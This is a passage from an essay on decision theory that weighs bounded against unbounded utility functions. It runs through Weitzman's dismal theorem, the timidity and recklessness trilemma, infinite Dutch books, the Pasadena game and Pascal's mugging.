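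This resembles Menger's game, but with ever larger losses in place of ever larger prizes, and the objection to it is similar. Ikefuji and colleagues observe that we don't spend everything we have to stop dikes from bursting or to protect children from a dangerous street, and they find it incredible that a society would give up all its wealth to avert a catastrophe.

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" states that the amount society should pay today for an extra unit of future consumption grows without limit as the lowest possible level of consumption approaches zero. Weitzman made the amount finite by assuming a floor above zero, which he based on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If the destruction of civilisation is valued, per person, at 100 times present consumption, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. At 1,000 times, it is about 0.1%. Leaving aside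 any discount for time, a one in 10,000 chance of falling to the 1% floor adds about one unit to what society should pay, and the same chance of falling to the 0.1% floor adds about a hundred.

In *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, Arrow and Priebsch (2014) chose to bound the utility function rather than restrict the gambles. Nearly fifty years after the Helsinki lectures, Arrow still held that a theory of expected utility must do one or the other. He and Priebsch noted that a restriction would have to exclude the fat-tailed distributions popular in climate models, which give extreme outcomes unusually high probabilities. They therefore proposed several tractable functions that are bounded above and below, and linked them to Arrow's old hypothesis of rising relative risk aversion.

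A bound on utility isn't enough to escape the dismal theorem, however, because the theorem concerns marginal utility. The square root is bounded below by zero, but its marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and Weitzman's expectation is still infinite. Weitzman shows that the same happens with any function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number as consumption approaches zero. Ikefuji and colleagues give an exact condition for avoiding this in a similar model, for agents whose relative risk aversion rises with wealth while their absolute risk aversion (−u″/u′) falls. The condition amounts to requiring that marginal utility be finite at zero consumption.

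The function x/(x+c) meets this condition. With present consumption set at 1, an extra unit at zero consumption is worth (1+c)²/c² times as much as one today, so the expected value can't exceed that figure. The limit is 121 for c = 0.1 and 10,201 for c = 0.01. Yet at present consumption the two functions have almost the same relative risk aversion, about 1.8 and 2.0, so we could hardly tell which to use from how people treat ordinary risks.

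Weitzman expected this difficulty. "It is easy to put arbitrary bounds on utility functions", he wrote, but the answer then depends on a number that nobody knows how to choose. Ikefuji and colleagues are more hopeful. They added uncertainty to a simplified version of William Nordhaus's climate model, and replaced the power function with the exponential and with what they call Pareto utility, a family that includes x/(x+c). They set the difficult parameters by asking experts for initial values and revising them after seeing the policies that resulted, and found that minor, reasonable changes made little difference to the best policy. This finding is useful to a policymaker, but it covers only small changes around values the experts had already accepted, whereas Weitzman was worried about uncertainty over orders of magnitude. A suitable bounded function makes the analysis possible, but does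 not determine how much society should pay.

In *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) assume that each person's utility is bounded above and below, an assumption they describe as "made famous by Arrow". Nicholas Stern's earlier review of climate economics had used logarithmic utility, which is unbounded. The three want to add up the utilities of everyone who will ever live, without giving later generations less weight merely because they come later. Because the number of future people has no fixed limit, this total can be arbitrarily large even when each person's utility is bounded. They therefore also restrict the domain, requiring the expected number of people who live before humanity dies out to be finite.

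## Why do many philosophers reject a bound on utility?

Philosophers who reject bounded utility usually have in mind goods other than money, such as lives saved. The millionth life saved seems to matter as much as the first. A bound on the utility of wealth is fairly easy to accept, because extra money adds less happiness the more a person already has.

### Do lives add up without limit?

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that on the most natural form of utilitarianism, helping n people is n times as good as helping one, however large n is. Giving extra weight to the worst off or valuing equality doesn't by itself create a limit. They find a lower bound even harder to believe, because further years of misery don't seem to get less bad as they add up. Any particular bounded function also looks arbitrary. If x is the number of lives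 saved, x/(x+1000) reaches half its upper bound at 1,000 lives, and it is hard to see why the halfway point should be 1,000 rather than a million.

The usual reply is that utility in Savage's sense represents preferences among gambles, not amounts of good. An agent can believe that saving three million lives is exactly three times as good as saving one million, and still choose to save one million for certain over an even chance of saving three million. This choice reflects caution, not a belief that the additional lives matter less. The constant 1,000 then describes how cautious the agent is, and is no more arbitrary than any other degree of caution.

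Someone who thinks that we should rank gambles by their expected good can't give this reply. On that view the utility of an outcome is the amount of good in it, so if good has no limit, neither has utility. Others can give it, but a bounded utility may lead them to choose an option that is worse for everyone. Suppose we can give each of a million people one extra year of life, or toss a coin and give each of them ten years on heads and nothing on tails. If we apply x/(x+1000) to the total number of years, the safe option has a utility of 0.999 and the coin toss just under 0.5, so we choose the safe option. Yet each person's expected gain is five years from the coin toss and only one from the safe option. If expected years measure how good a gamble is for a person, we have chosen the worse option for each of the million. The economist John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 implies that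 only a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities avoids such conflicts in general. A defender of the bound can answer that the coin toss has an even chance of giving nobody anything, and that no single person's expectation reflects this shared risk.

In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) adapts an argument from the philosopher Vann McGee that is harder to answer this way, because it rests directly on a choice between gambles. A coin flip determines whether the world contains one happy person or 100n newborn babies, of whom only n will survive to lead happy lives. We can either give the lone person, if there is one, an extra chocolate bar, or save all 100n babies, if there are any. If the utility of n happy lives is already close enough to the bound, an agent with bounded utility chooses the chocolate bar. With x/(x+1000), and a chocolate bar worth a millionth of a life, this happens once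 n reaches about a trillion. With a constant larger than 1,000, the required n is larger but still finite.

Here the defender of a bound has to question the intuition itself. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) mentions an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. The paper uses this result to cast doubt on intuitions in favour of a bound, but if people's judgements about thousands of birds are unreliable, their judgements about trillions of babies are suspect too.

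### Refusing a small risk

A bound also makes an agent timid. When much is already secure, the agent refuses a small added risk even for an arbitrarily large gain. Suppose an agent with the utility function x/(x+1000) is sure of 1,000,000 good years, which have a utility of about 0.999001. A 99.9% chance of a larger number, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility below 0.999 however large the number is, so the agent refuses. If the chance rises only slightly, to 99.95%, the agent accepts any number above about two million.

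Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999, and repeats the offer 50,000 times. Each trade looks too good to refuse, but someone who makes them all has less than one chance in 10^21 of surviving the night. The agent whose utility for x years is x/(x+1000) makes six trades and refuses the seventh, which leaves it with a 99.4% chance of a million years.

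The story leads to a trilemma. A theory that advises against some of these trades is timid. One that never does is reckless, meaning that it advises giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something vast. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Expected utility theory is timid if utility is bounded above and reckless if it is not.

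Timidity is harder to defend when the possible loss is small. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and if it wins, a machine saves 1,000 lives. We can modify the machine so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. This is surely an improvement. Each further modification multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller, so after a thousand modifications the machine saves either 10^1003 lives or none. The agent whose utility from saving x lives is x/(x+1000) refuses the seventh modification. If the ticket wins, the agent has given up a 99% chance of saving nine billion more people for a 1% chance of saving one more.

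Beckstead and Thomas don't conclude that utility is unbounded, because recklessness also has serious problems. From reckless preferences alone, without assuming expected utility, they construct a relative of Menger's game that is better than each of its own outcomes. Reckless preferences must therefore violate either a strict version of Savage's P7 or the principle that a gamble is at least as good as another if it never turns out worse. A reckless agent is also likely to become obsessed with infinite rewards. If a one in a trillion chance of some very long life is better than a hundred certain years, so is the same chance of an endless life. A civilisation of such agents might devote nearly all its resources to searching for infinite value instead of building a finite utopia, even if it was almost certain that no infinite value could be found.

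It is also hard to escape both problems by abandoning expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory lets agents give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble, but it is still reckless if utility is unbounded. A rule that gives almost no weight to the extreme tails of a gamble avoids recklessness, but it has strange results near its cut-off, where it can rank a chance of creating one life above an almost identical chance of creating 10^80.

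### Distant goods

If utility depends on the total amount of good in the world, goods that an agent can't affect may change what it should do. Suppose the agent can save 1,000 lives for certain or take a 10% chance of saving 100,000, and its bounded utility function is x/(x+1000), where x is the number of good lives. If there are no other lives, the certain rescue has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.099. But if a million people are living good lives in a distant galaxy, the gamble adds about nine times as much expected utility as the certain rescue. The agent would therefore need to know how many people live in the distant galaxy before choosing between the two rescues.

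Hayden Wilkinson makes a similar objection in a 2022 defence of "fanaticism", which is nearly the same as recklessness. Wilkinson borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who argued against another theory on the grounds that we shouldn't need to study ancient Egypt to decide whether to have children. Beckstead and Thomas add that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty can't become trivial just because many great things happened in remote galaxies long ago.

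An exponential utility function avoids part of this problem. With u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k), adding b distant lives to every outcome multiplies all differences in utility by the same factor, e^(−b/k), so the ranking of gambles stays the same. This also holds if b is uncertain, provided it is independent of how the gambles turn out. But the function has no lower bound if the total can become arbitrarily negative, as it might if some lives are bad.

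The function also fails if the distant goods are correlated with the agent's prospects. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, n distant lives exist with probability p. The agent can create N lives in exactly the states where the distant ones exist, or n lives in other states with a much smaller probability q. Even if N is a trillion times n and p is a trillion times q, a timid theory will in some such cases fail to prefer the first option, because the distant lives already bring utility close to its bound. A defender could apply the bound only to the difference the agent makes, but the ranking then depends on what counts as doing nothing.

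Goodsell, who defends unbounded utility, thinks the Egyptian argument proves too much. If it worked, it would also support Anteriority, the principle that two gambles are equally good if they give every possible person the same chances of each level of welfare. But Goodsell proves that if there are infinitely many possible people, Anteriority contradicts very weak principles of decision theory. This removes one of the most natural arguments for unbounded utility, although the intuition about poverty and remote galaxies remains.

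### What unbounded utility costs

McGee, whose argument for unbounded utility Goodsell adapts, also showed in 1999 how to exploit an agent who has it. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, give a version with numbers, which we can read as units of utility. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails and offers an endless list of bets:

| | Tails on toss 1 | Tails on toss 2 | Tails on toss 3 | Expected gain |
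|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 × 3 = 3/2 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | 0 | −4/2 + 9/4 = 1/4 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −10 | +21 | −10/4 + 21/8 = 1/8 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −22 | −22/8 + 45/16 = 1/16 |

Bet 4 also pays 45 if the first tails comes on toss 4, and the list continues in the same way. (Bet 1 loses 1 if tails never comes, which has probability zero.) Every bet is favourable, but an agent who takes them all loses exactly 1 whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. An agent with bounded utility is safe from this Dutch book, because the stakes grow without limit.

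Arntzenius and his co-authors reply that the trouble comes from having infinitely many decisions to make, not from the utility function. The first n bets together have an expected gain of 2 − 1/2^n, so adding one more always raises it, but taking all of them is worse than taking none. Since every set of bets is worse than some other, we can hardly blame the agent for not choosing a best one. They also describe a Dutch book with small stakes. God picks one of infinitely many planets, and Gabriel thinks each is equally likely. For every n, Satan offers Gabriel a bet that loses 2 if God picks planet n and wins 1/2^n otherwise. Gabriel takes them all, loses 2 on one of them and wins less than 1 on the rest. Savage's axioms allow an agent to give every planet a probability of zero, so a bound on utility doesn't protect against every infinite Dutch book.

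Russell and Isaacs avoid this reply with a story that involves only two decisions. Lin values money in proportion to its amount and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A stranger across town offers her 100 dollars plus a ticket for another such game, played with a separate coin, in exchange for hers. The trip costs 50 dollars, less than the extra 100 dollars, so she goes. At the door she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid 16 dollars. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home 50 dollars poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, so staying at home was certain to be better.

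Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. The principle applies when the states are divided into a finite or infinite list of events, each with a positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another given each event, it must be at least as good overall, and if it is also better given some event, it must be better overall. Savage's P2 already implies this for finite lists. Russell and Isaacs argue that the best reasons for the finite principle, such as that nobody should pay to avoid free information, support the infinite one equally well. Replying that Lin's earlier and later selves each choose rationally but fail to cooperate would undermine the finite principle too.

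If utilities are real numbers, the principle implies that they are bounded. Without that assumption, it rules out only endless sequences of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the last, and it still allows some goods to be infinitely better than others. Even so, Russell and Isaacs have doubts about their principle, because it condemns preferences that seem sensible. Their example is Methuselah, who would give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of a longer life, if the extra life were long enough.

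In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (Christiano 2022), the contradiction doesn't even require the agent to have a utility function. Suppose there are outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂, … such that x_n for certain is always worse than an even chance of x_(n+1) or x₀. Let L be the gamble

L = ½x₀ + ¼x₁ + ⅛x₂ + …

We can now improve each x_n in L by replacing it with an even chance of x_(n+1) or x₀. The outcome x₀ again has a total probability of 1/2, x₁ has half of 1/2, x₂ has half of 1/4, and so on, so improving every part of L gives us L again. To keep unbounded utility, we must therefore reject the principle that improving every part of a gamble improves the whole, at least for gambles with infinitely many parts.

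If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, some gambles have no clear value. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, a player wins 2 if the coin-tossing ends on the first toss, loses 2 if it ends on the second, wins 8/3 on the third, loses 4 on the fourth, and so on. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which adds up to ln 2, or about 0.69. But repeatedly taking one positive term and then two negative ones halves the total, and other orders can give any total. Nothing in expected utility theory determines which order is right.

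Christiano uses alternating gains and losses to attack a weaker principle, which says that a mixture of gambles is better than x if each of them is better than x, and worse than x if each is worse. Suppose the prizes are 1, −3, 9, −27, …, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …. If we pair each gain with the loss after it, every pair is worse than nothing. If we set the first gain aside and pair each loss with the gain after it, every part is better than nothing. The principle then implies that the whole gamble is both worse and better than nothing. Christiano suggests that someone committed to unbounded utility give up probabilities as a way to describe uncertainty. Readers of the post proposed a milder response, which is to restrict the domain as Fishburn does.

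Goodsell's defence of unbounded utility is less drastic. He keeps P2, the requirement that the agent can compare any two gambles, and stochastic dominance, which says that moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones always improves a gamble. He gives up only P7 and the extension of P2 to infinite lists of events, and proves that the remaining principles are consistent. An agent can therefore have unbounded utility and still always prefer an option that is certain to turn out better. But the proof doesn't prevent Lin from wasting her 50 dollars.

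Goodsell must also give up the natural idea that gaining one gamble while losing an equally good one makes no difference. Let Z be a St Petersburg game that starts from the second toss. Let F pay 2 if the first toss lands tails and twice Z's prize if it lands heads, and let F′ do the reverse. All three games offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they should be equally good. Gaining F while losing Z should then make no difference, and neither should gaining F′ while losing Z. But the two exchanges together give F + F′ − 2Z, which equals 2 however the coin lands. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, respond to conflicts of this kind by denying that such games must be equally good. Goodsell thinks that is too much to give up, and rejects the idea about exchanges instead.

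### Pascal's mugging

All these contradictions rely on infinitely many possible outcomes or infinitely many bets. Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007 and Nick Bostrom developed in 2009, needs neither. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises a vast reward tomorrow. The promise is almost certainly a lie, but if your utility is unbounded, the stranger can name a finite reward large enough to outweigh your doubts, unless your confidence in the promise falls as fast as the reward grows. Excluding infinite gambles from the theory doesn't avoid the problem, because the stranger offers a single finite prize. The case resembles the practical ethical question of how much to spend on a tiny chance of helping an enormous number of future people. An agent with bounded utility can refuse the stranger, because no reward makes up for a small enough chance of getting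 it.

This protection may disappear if the agent is unsure whether value is bounded. Beckstead and Thomas consider an agent who divides its confidence among several theories of value and uses expected utility to handle that uncertainty too. If the agent also prefers any option that is better according to some of the theories and worse according to none, its utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. A single unbounded theory then makes the sum unbounded, however little confidence the agent has in it. Beckstead and Thomas note that one could take this as an objection to treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts.
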